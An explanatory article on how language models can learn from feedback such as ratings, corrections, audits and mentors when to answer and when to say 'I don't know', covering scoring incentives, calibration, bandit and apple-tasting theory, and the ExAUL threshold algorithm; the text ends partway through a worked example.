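# Learning when to say "I don't know" from real-world feedback

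## Why exams reward guessing, and what consequences could teach

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue a passage word by word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When the model lacks a fact, it can still produce a fluent sentence about it, and researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination. The model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer or act, by saying "I don't know", deferring to someone else or showing nothing. Learning from real-world feedback when to abstain means adjusting the choice between answering and abstaining based on what happens afterwards, such as a user's correction, a program that crashes, a journal's retraction of a paper or an event that proves a forecast wrong.

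*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to the exams used to evaluate models. Most of these exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. The paper proves that under such scoring, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of being asked for a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing improves a model's ranking over thousands of questions. People take such exams too, but they learn the value of admitting doubt elsewhere, "in the school of hard knocks", where they soon regret making up things like an acquaintance's birthday.

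Scoring is half of the explanation, and the other half is pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but the errors persist because test scoring rewards guessing.

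Of ten influential benchmarks that the team examined, nine grade answers as either right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. OpenAI reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first and hides its much higher error rate. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, is 99% for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is about 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

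The proof shows which policy scores best, but not how much any one benchmark shaped any one model. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models through developers, who choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested that incentive with a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded it. But when a point was deducted for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the net score from 0.43 to 0.52.

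Both papers propose stating the penalty in the test itself. A question would include an instruction to answer only above 75% confidence, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some human exams use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The team wants the instruction added to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when many others reward guessing.

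Models can change how often they answer when told how they will be scored. In a separate run of SimpleQA with no scoring instructions, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, behind o4-mini's 20.6%. When the instructions rewarded only correct answers, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

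### The answer threshold

Let p be the probability that an answer is right. Let λ be the error cost: the loss from a wrong answer when a right answer gains 1 and abstaining gains 0. The expected value of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering is the better choice exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That fraction is the answer threshold. It is 0 when errors cost nothing, 50% when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 3 and 90% when λ is 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, which is a slip: its own formula gives 3.)

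The rule is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs, and how its errors fall as it rejects more of them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of abstaining, in which a classifier minimizes its expected loss.

A model that is 60% sure of an answer should guess on an ordinary exam, because guessing averages 0.6 points and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer loses λ points, the best choice depends on λ, even though the model's knowledge stays the same. If λ is 3, guessing averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. If λ is 1, guessing averages 0.2, so it should answer.

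The same arithmetic changes the SimpleQA comparison. With λ at 1, OpenAI's published percentages give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. With λ at 3, they give −56 and −201. A model that abstained from every question would score 0 and beat both, because both give too many wrong answers. Training with such penalties could therefore reward a model for never answering.

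### Two things to learn

The threshold rule needs the probability that an answer is right and the amount of harm it would do if wrong. The probability depends on the model and the question. A model can learn to estimate it from an exam, because an answer key is enough to check whether the model is right on about six in ten of the questions where it is 60% sure. The harm depends on who relies on the answer and what they do next. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Answer keys don't include that difference, so whoever sets the exam has to invent a number for the harm.

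In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues wrote that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect its likely harm in the real world, but they considered this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Stating the confidence threshold makes the grading fair even if the threshold is arbitrary. Vempala, in a talk with the same title, likewise lets the target confidence change with the context.

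In practice, the invented penalty for a wrong answer is often 1 point. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a knowledge test, run by Artificial Analysis, that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The test has had some success. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers it under factuality, whereas the previous year's edition had noted that hallucination benchmarks were struggling to gain traction. But a 50% threshold is far too low for recommending a drug dose, and it is probably too high for suggesting cat names.

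Knowing more does not always make a model guess less. In the spring of 2026, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 knew more than its peers on that test but gave wrong answers more often and admitted ignorance less often.

Confusing the two numbers leads developers to correct the wrong one. Chow's rule assumes correct probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on medical questions but gets only 60% of them right. With λ at 3, it clears the 75% threshold, answers, and loses 0.6 per question on average. A developer might respond by raising the threshold to 85%, which misstates λ when the error is in the estimate of p. This stops the losses, but the model also stops answering questions on other subjects where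 its 80% confidence is accurate. A user whose λ is 1 also loses medical answers that were worth 0.2 each on average.

Open scoring helps distinguish the two faults. In runs from February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring rule along with each question. At λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had always abstained. The instructions stated the penalty for errors, so ignorance of it cannot explain the result. Kalai and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. The models may also have made reasonable estimates but failed to turn them into decisions to abstain, and the scores alone cannot rule this out.

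Outside an exam, users rarely state a threshold, as the same paper acknowledges. The consequences of wrong answers could provide information that exams cannot. One person laughs at a wrong answer and moves on, while another loses a day's work to it. A system that records this difference has evidence about λ, while one that records only that both answers were wrong has evidence about p.

### Calibration and scoring rules

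A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

Pretraining tends to produce calibration as a by-product. The model minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If its high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should have little of this overconfidence left. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

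Calibration alone does not make predictions useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. As the *Nature* paper points out, a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, also has no calibration error.

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better on both. Suppose a model believes a claim with probability 0.6:

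| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite |

Under both rules, a model that is 60% sure gets its best expected score by saying 0.6, though saying 0.5 is only slightly worse. Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honesty. If the penalty were the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, without squaring, the model's expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.40 for saying 1.0, so it would learn to exaggerate. The log score's penalty for false certainty has no upper limit, while the Brier score's penalty on a single claim is at most 1.

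The Brier score is directly linked to the answer threshold. Consider an exam that draws the threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the earlier scoring rule, with λ = t/(1 − t), multiplied by 1 − t. A model that states probability r answers whenever t is below r. Averaged over all thresholds, it scores r − r²/2 if the answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. Apart from a term that depends only on whether the answer is right, this is minus half the Brier score. Training on the Brier score therefore prepares a model for a range of error penalties without specifying which one applies.

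### From feedback to a changed model

An exam with an answer key shows what every possible reply would have scored. A model in use normally receives bandit feedback, which shows the result of the action taken but not what other actions would have earned. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler sees the payout only of the arm just pulled. If an assistant recommends the 9:15 train and the traveler misses a connection, nobody learns what would have happened on the 8:45.

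Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what it does rather than giving it examples to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model on new prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. How heavily errors are penalized depends on the raters' choices rather than an explicit rule, and raters often cannot tell whether an answer is true.

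The practice stage commonly uses a policy gradient, a method that makes rewarded outputs more probable and the rest less so. A widely used form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose that of six answers, three are right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know".

| | Ordinary exam (λ = 0) | λ = 3 |
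|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the group | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right answer, relative to average | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong answer, relative to average | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "I don't know", relative to average | −0.5 | +0.5 |

On the ordinary exam, training makes "I don't know" less probable, exactly as it would a wrong answer. When λ is 3, training makes abstaining more probable and the five attempted answers less probable in total. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes their size but not their sign. Researchers have trained models directly on such penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that combined GRPO with randomly drawn thresholds, although this kind of training can fail badly.

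Developers often penalize a model for drifting from its starting version. They subtract from the reward a multiple, usually written β, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well, but it also means that a model that rarely abstained at the start learns to abstain more slowly. If training has raised the probability of "I don't know" from 1% to 50%, each such reply adds the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9, to the estimated divergence. With β at 0.1, that takes 0.39 off the reward, a large deduction when a right answer earns 1.

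### What arrives after an answer

The signals available in use differ in how soon they come, who judges, what they leave out, and whether they inform p, λ or both. A resolved forecast is good evidence about p but usually gives none about λ. A failed task can inform both if someone records the hours or money lost. A thumbs-down mixes the two, since a user may give one because the answer was false, because the error caused large losses, or because the tone was irritating. The delays below are typical orders of magnitude.

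| Signal | Usual delay | Who judges | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs up or down | Seconds to minutes | The user, often before acting on the answer | Errors the user cannot spot, and any error in an answer that nobody rates |
| Correction in the conversation | Minutes | The user, who may be mistaken | Errors on subjects the user knows less about than the model, and errors found after the conversation ends |
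| Undone edit to a text or program | Minutes to days | The user or a colleague who reviews the work | Errors that nobody rereads, or that someone repairs by hand without undoing the edit |
| Failed task | Seconds for an automatic test, weeks or more for a fault in daily use | A test program, or whoever notices the failure | Faults that the test does not cover, and wrong steps that still led to a passing result |
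| Retraction of a published source | Months to years | Editors, authors or investigators | Errors in work that nobody investigates, and the model's own misreading of sound sources |
| Resolved forecast | Days to years, often on a date set in advance | Whoever applies the agreed rule to the event | Bad reasoning behind a lucky forecast, and misplaced confidence that shows only over many forecasts |

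## Abstaining hides whether the answer would have been right

Ratings, corrections and failed tasks provide feedback only when a model answers. After an "I don't know", the user has nothing to rate or correct and usually looks elsewhere without reporting the right answer. This is one-sided feedback, meaning that only one of two possible actions, in this case answering, reveals an outcome. The model's estimate of its own ability can therefore stay wrong for as long as it abstains.

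Suppose a model would answer 90% of questions about tenancy law correctly but estimates its accuracy at 60%. The answer threshold is 80%, so λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4. The model abstains because it expects answering to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 point per question. Answering would actually score an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points. Over 1,000 questions, the model misses out on 500 points, and its estimate stays at 60% because it gave no answers that could have changed it.

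A short trial would correct the estimate. If the estimate rests on ten earlier answers, six of them right, then 20 more answers at 90% accuracy would bring the record to about 24 right out of 30, which is the threshold. Those 20 answers would earn about 10 points, but at the estimated accuracy of 60%, their expected score is a loss of 20. A model that maximizes its expected score on each question separately therefore never gives them.

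Overconfidence is easier to correct because the model keeps answering and its mistakes can be seen. A model that is 60% accurate but estimates 90% will make about eight mistakes in 20 questions, when its estimate implied two. Bad luck at the start is enough to make this difference matter. Suppose a developer tries a model on ten questions from each of many topics and switches off every topic with three or more errors. About 7% of the topics where the model is 90% accurate will fail by chance, and they will stay off because the model no longer gives answers that could show it is accurate. About 17% of the topics where it is 60% accurate will pass by chance, but later errors will reveal the problem.

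Lenders have the same problem, because they see whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a lender's model can keep rejecting good applicants because the training data never includes the repayments that would correct it. The paper's method optimistically adds each new applicant to the data as if the loan had been repaid, retrains the model, and lends if the retrained model predicts repayment. The added example barely changes the prediction when many similar applicants have defaulted, but it can change the decision when there are few similar cases. Among applicants whom the ordinary model would reject, the method was three to five times more likely to accept those who would repay than those who would not.

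Statisticians call such data selective labels, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) lists bail and hiring as further cases. A court, for example, cannot observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. Retraining only on the visible outcomes can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted case turns out well, so each round of retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

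Mistaken low confidence is easier to correct in a language model than in a lender, because the model's estimates for different topics share parameters. Feedback on contract law may also shift its confidence on tenancy law. Exams with answer keys can correct it too. Correction is hardest for questions that have no answer key and little in common with the questions the model answers.

### Apple tasting

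*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave the problem its standard form. A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a language model, tasting means answering, and a good apple is a question the model would get right. Counting the two mistakes equally corresponds to λ = 1.

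Their analysis starts from a learner that sees every outcome, tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates their result that a randomized version, which sees only the apples it tastes, makes on average at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes over T apples. With M₊ = 10, M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000, the limit rises from 14 mistakes to 410.

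The square root comes from balancing the rotten apples tasted against the good apples discarded. Suppose the learner tastes a random share q of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then tastes up to qT rotten apples. Each kind of apple it wrongly discards goes unnoticed for about 1/q encounters, which adds M₋/q mistakes in total. The sum of the two is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), here 2%, and each is then 200.

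How many extra mistakes the missing feedback causes depends on what the learner has to find out. Raman and colleagues study the minimax number of mistakes, meaning the number that the best learner makes on the hardest possible sequence. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything and make only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, a learner that discards everything misses it each time, and a learner that tastes every new kind keeps biting into rotten apples. With full feedback, the minimax number is one for both problems, but under apple tasting it grows like √T over T apples for the second. Similarly, a model that is weak on one topic can discover this by answering and making few mistakes, but it is much harder to discover the one topic among very many on which a model is strong.

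Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the learner's repertoire fits the data perfectly, the number of mistakes over T apples can only stay constant, grow as √T or grow as T. With full feedback, the √T rate cannot occur. When outcomes are noisy and even the best rule sometimes errs, the regret of a learnable problem, meaning the number of mistakes beyond the best rule's, grows at about √T. Their algorithm for this case tastes every apple with at least a small fixed probability. For ten candidate rules and 10,000 apples, that minimum is about 1%, and the algorithm is guaranteed to make at most 455 more mistakes than the best rule.

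Tasting does not have to be random. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved that when some rule fits perfectly, a learner without randomness can handle every problem that a randomized learner can. For some problems, its guarantee is weaker by a factor of √(log T), which is about three for 10,000 apples. Other current work, such as *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss*, uses confidence bounds to decide when a tasting is worth the risk.

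In all of these results, the learner cannot control the order in which the apples arrive. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order from a known batch of n cases, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview first. When some rule fits perfectly, they find four possible rates: a constant, a slowly growing number of at most about log n, roughly √n, and n.

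Choosing the order of questions can greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose a model gets every question right up to some unknown level of difficulty and every harder one wrong. If it answers from easiest to hardest and stops at its first error, it makes one mistake. If an adversary chooses the order and difficulty is a continuous scale, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Choosing the order doesn't help in the search for one good kind of question among many, where the loss is still about √n. Users choose the order in which a deployed assistant receives questions, so mainly developers who run a pilot on a prepared set can use this advantage.

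### What each choice reveals

Apple tasting treats discarding as a prediction that the apple is rotten. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) treats abstention as a choice with its own loss. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one and c, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Answering is better when the chance of error is below c, so the answer threshold is 1 − c. c equals 1/(1 + λ), and it is 0.2 in the tenancy example, where the threshold is 80%.

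The learner chooses among K rules, each of which answers some questions and abstains on others. Cortes and colleagues draw the feedback as a graph, with an arrow from one rule to another if following the first reveals the second's loss. If the learner answers, it receives the right label and can score every rule, including those that would have abstained, since the loss for abstaining is always c. The rule it followed therefore has arrows to all the others. If the learner abstains, it can score only the rules that also abstain, so the arrows go only to those.

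The EXP3-ABS algorithm chooses rules at random, favoring those with low estimated losses. When it observes a loss, it divides that loss by the probability of having observed it, so an error that had a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts ten times. On average, this compensates for the errors it doesn't observe. Even if an adversary picks the questions, the regret after T rounds is at most √(2(c² + 1)T log K). With c = 0.2, K = 10 rules and T = 10,000 questions, that is about 219, or 0.02 per question.

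Averaging only the visible losses would give wrong estimates. Take a rule that answers half of all questions and errs on 10% of those. With c = 0.2, its average loss is 0.15. Suppose the learner answers 200 of 1,000 questions, chosen without regard to this rule. The learner can score the rule on those 200, half of which the rule answers, and on the 400 others where both abstain. The average loss over these 600 is about 0.18, which makes the rule look worse than it is because abstentions are overrepresented. Cortes and colleagues identified this bias in a standard bandit method and designed another algorithm, UCB-GT, to avoid it. In their experiments, UCB-GT clearly outperformed a limited correction of the standard method.

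The setting fits a voice assistant that says it did not understand, which makes the user's conversation longer. But it optimistically assumes that the system learns the right label every time it answers. A thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong, and the ExAUL algorithm from *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) works with this kind of partial feedback. Logs without abstentions avoid the missing labels, but they contain no evidence of how users react to "I don't know".

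### When abstaining brings the right answer

Sometimes a system gets feedback only when it abstains. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) considers a small device, such as a smart speaker, that can either classify an input itself or send it to a large, accurate model on a server. The server supplies the right label when the device abstains, but nobody checks the answers the device gives itself. These labels therefore correct excessive caution, but overconfidence can last indefinitely.

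Both papers use the example of a doctor who orders more tests instead of making a diagnosis. Cortes and colleagues assume that the learner never sees the true diagnosis after abstaining, whereas Gangrade and colleagues assume that the learner does. Which assumption holds depends on whether somebody sends the result back to the learner. A company whose assistant hands difficult questions to human staff can choose between the two situations by storing or discarding the staff's answers.

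Gangrade and colleagues compare their learner with the rule that, in hindsight, makes no mistakes and abstains least. Their method keeps a list of candidate rules. When the remaining rules agree about an input, it follows them. When they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p, obtains the label and removes every rule that would have answered wrongly. Otherwise it gives one of the answers they propose. Over T inputs, this adds about pT abstentions, and a faulty rule can cause about 1/p mistakes before a random abstention leads to its removal.

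Setting p to different powers of T gives the tradeoff: about T^μ mistakes against T^(1−μ) excess abstentions, where μ lies between 0 and 1. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| μ | Mistakes | Abstentions beyond those of the best error-free rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 10 |

At μ = 1/2, the learner makes about 100 mistakes and consults the server about 100 more times than if it had known the best rule from the start. The best rule may itself abstain thousands of times, and the 100 doesn't include those abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions, so making fewer mistakes requires proportionally more abstentions.

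The constants matter in practice. With ten candidate rules, 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, the formula for the balanced case permits about 17,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of questions and so guarantees nothing. The method did much better in trials on photographs and gas-sensor readings, with 600 candidate rules. All of those rules made errors, so the trials used a looser condition for removing one. The learner then abstained about as often as the most accurate rule did, or less often.

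### Trying doubtful answers on people

All of these methods explore, meaning they sometimes take an action that looks worse in order to learn from it. When a model explores by answering, someone may rely on the answer.

If the model answering the tenancy questions is either 90% or 60% accurate, a trial of 20 answers distinguishes the two fairly well. At 90%, the model keeps answering and earns about 500 points over 1,000 questions. At 60%, it loses about 20 points and stops. The trial is worthwhile on average even if the chance of 90% accuracy is only about 4%. But if the accuracy is 60%, about eight tenants receive wrong legal advice and may miss a deadline because of it. Taking the average offsets their losses against other people's gains, and these tenants never agreed to that exchange.

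The same trial is harder to justify when the stakes are higher. With a threshold of 99%, which might suit a drug dose, λ is 99. A model that is 99.5% accurate still gains 0.5 points per answer, but one that is 60% accurate loses 39, or 780 over the trial's 20 answers. The trial would now be worthwhile only if the chance of the higher accuracy were above about 61%. Twenty answers would also be far too few to distinguish 99.5% accuracy from 98%, which is below the threshold.

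In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either abstain, which earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that because losses have no limit, a learner that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms act this way, since they begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting in regions where the evidence already shows harm. They also show that if every input is far from anything familiar, the learner cannot explore safely and has to keep abstaining.

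Liaw and Plaut's guarantee assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, which is often untrue of language. Questions about an adult's dose and a child's dose may differ by one word, but an answer that is harmless for the adult can be dangerous for the child. The regret bound also weakens exponentially as the number of features describing an input grows, so they consider it most meaningful when there are few features.

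### Checking a random sample of withheld answers

The payments company Stripe has used a form of random audit for years. Stripe's documentation acknowledges that when its software blocks a payment as fraudulent, nobody finds out whether the payment was legitimate. Training only on payments that went through would leave out much of the fraud, and according to the abstract of a Stripe talk at PyData, new models would "forget" how to detect it.

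Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains the remedy with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. Stripe lets a random 5% of those through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and 20,000 were legitimate. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold, so the system catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Each of the 5,000 payments gets a weight of 20 when the next model is trained.

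For factual questions, a developer can run the audit without showing users doubtful answers. An answer is right or wrong whether or not a user sees it, unlike a loan, which has no outcome if nobody makes it. The model can store its answer and show the user "I don't know", and an expert can check a sample later. If a developer checks 5% of 1,000 withheld tenancy answers, about 45 of the 50 should be right, compared with the 30 expected from the model's own estimate of 60%. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the sample is just large enough to show that accuracy exceeds the 80% threshold.

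Such a check helps estimate p but not λ, because no user acted on the hidden answers, so none can report how much harm a wrong one would have done. The check also requires a reviewer who can tell whether an answer is right, which is hardest on the specialized questions where a cautious model abstains.

Manapat prefers to let through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. Each payment is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. This makes good use of a limited budget for deliberate losses, such as $10,000 a month in Manapat's example. But it relies on the scores being roughly right. The tenancy answers are 20 points below their threshold because the model's confidence is wrong, so a sample concentrated near the threshold would seldom include them.

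*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends an audit rate that does not depend on the model's scores. It also warns against adding randomness only among the options that pass the threshold, because those below it would still have no chance of selection. A developer could combine the two approaches by checking a small fixed share of all withheld answers and using the rest of the budget to check those near the threshold.

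### Asking for help

An audit corrects the model later, but the person who asked still gets no answer. Passing the question to a human expert can both answer it and supply the missing label. The difficulty is knowing when to ask the expert, since a model that always asks has not learned to answer on its own.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this for irreversible mistakes. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up points, so small risks compound. A 1% risk taken 500 times leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case. They define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

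Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, where help in one region doesn't show the learner the right action in another. The learner has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

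The prospects improve if a learner could pick up the mentor's pattern of behavior in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if what is safe in one case is probably safe in a similar one. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues mostly follows the pattern that best fits the mentor's past actions. It asks for help at random with a small probability, and also whenever the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. The random questions keep its errors rare, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs keep each error small. As the number of rounds grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks approach zero.

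The share of rounds with a request for help can approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the limit on requests over T rounds grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 rounds, this is about 2,150 requests when n is 1 and about 8,000 when n is 10. Language models represent a question with thousands of numbers, so the formula implies no useful reduction in requests for them unless a much simpler description captures what makes two questions alike.

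A mentor's example also differs from a checked answer because it shows the model what to do, and that choice reflects the mentor's own view of both p and λ. If a lawyer declines to advise a tenant, the model can learn to decline in similar cases without finding out whether the lawyer was unsure of the law or worried about an eviction. It may then decline unnecessarily when a user has less at stake.

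In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to settings where each action affects what happens next. In their example, a learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner needs help because trying either action to find out which is which could leave it with low reward permanently. They prove that, under similar assumptions, a learner that starts with no knowledge but has a mentor can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

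## Setting an abstention threshold from thumbs up and thumbs down

Few deployed assistants have a mentor to consult, but many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* presents ExAUL, an algorithm that uses this kind of feedback to learn how confident a language model should be before it answers. Lee, Jung and Park first posted the method in June 2025 and have since revised it. They called an earlier version ExSUL in *From Bandit Regret to FDR Control*.

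The language model stays fixed. It drafts an answer to each question, and a scoring function gives the draft a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the user sees the draft. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know". Most of the experiments use a self-consistency score, for which the model answers the question five more times and a second model estimates how well those answers support the draft. Such a score need not be a probability, so 0.9 does not imply 90% accuracy. ExAUL must learn from the ratings which threshold keeps selective risk below a target α that the developer chooses, such as 10%.

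Each candidate threshold is one arm of a bandit. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, distinguish stochastic bandits, where each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, from adversarial bandits, where the rewards may change in hostile ways. ExAUL uses an adversarial bandit because users' questions change over time and some users try to make the model fail. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary picks each question after studying all earlier ones and the model's responses to them, as long as the adversary cannot predict which threshold the algorithm will randomly draw next.

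### The error cost inside the loss

ExAUL charges a threshold both for abstaining and for wrong answers:

loss = (a + κd) / (1 + κ)

Here a is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. If the model answers, d is the user's verdict, 1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for a thumbs-up. If it abstains, d is α. The weight κ determines how much risk matters compared with abstaining, and its default is √T for T questions. (The paper calls this weight λ, which here already means the error cost.)

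The loss is therefore 0 for a right answer, κ/(1 + κ) for a wrong one, and (1 + κα)/(1 + κ) for an abstention. Compared with abstaining, a right answer lowers the loss by (1 + κα)/(1 + κ), and a wrong one raises it by (κ(1 − α) − 1)/(1 + κ). The error cost λ is the increase divided by the decrease, or (κ(1 − α) − 1)/(1 + κα). For 30,000 questions and a 10% target, κ is about 173 and λ about 8.5, so answering has the lower expected loss when the draft is at least 89% likely to be right. As κ grows, λ approaches (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for a 10% target and 19 for a 5% target.

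By choosing α, the developer sets the same penalty for errors for every user. The algorithm uses the ratings only to learn which score corresponds to the required accuracy. If higher scores reliably mean better answers, drafts just above the best cutoff are about 89% likely to be right and those with higher scores are more likely still, so selective risk ends up below 10%.

### Three rounds with five thresholds

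In an example with 100 questions and a target of 10%, ExAUL chooses among the thresholds 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At threshold 0 the model always answers, and at threshold 1 it always abstains because scores stay below 1. With κ at 10, the loss is 0.91 for a wrong answer and 0.18 for an abstention. ExAUL starts by giving each threshold a 20% probability and draws one at random for each question.

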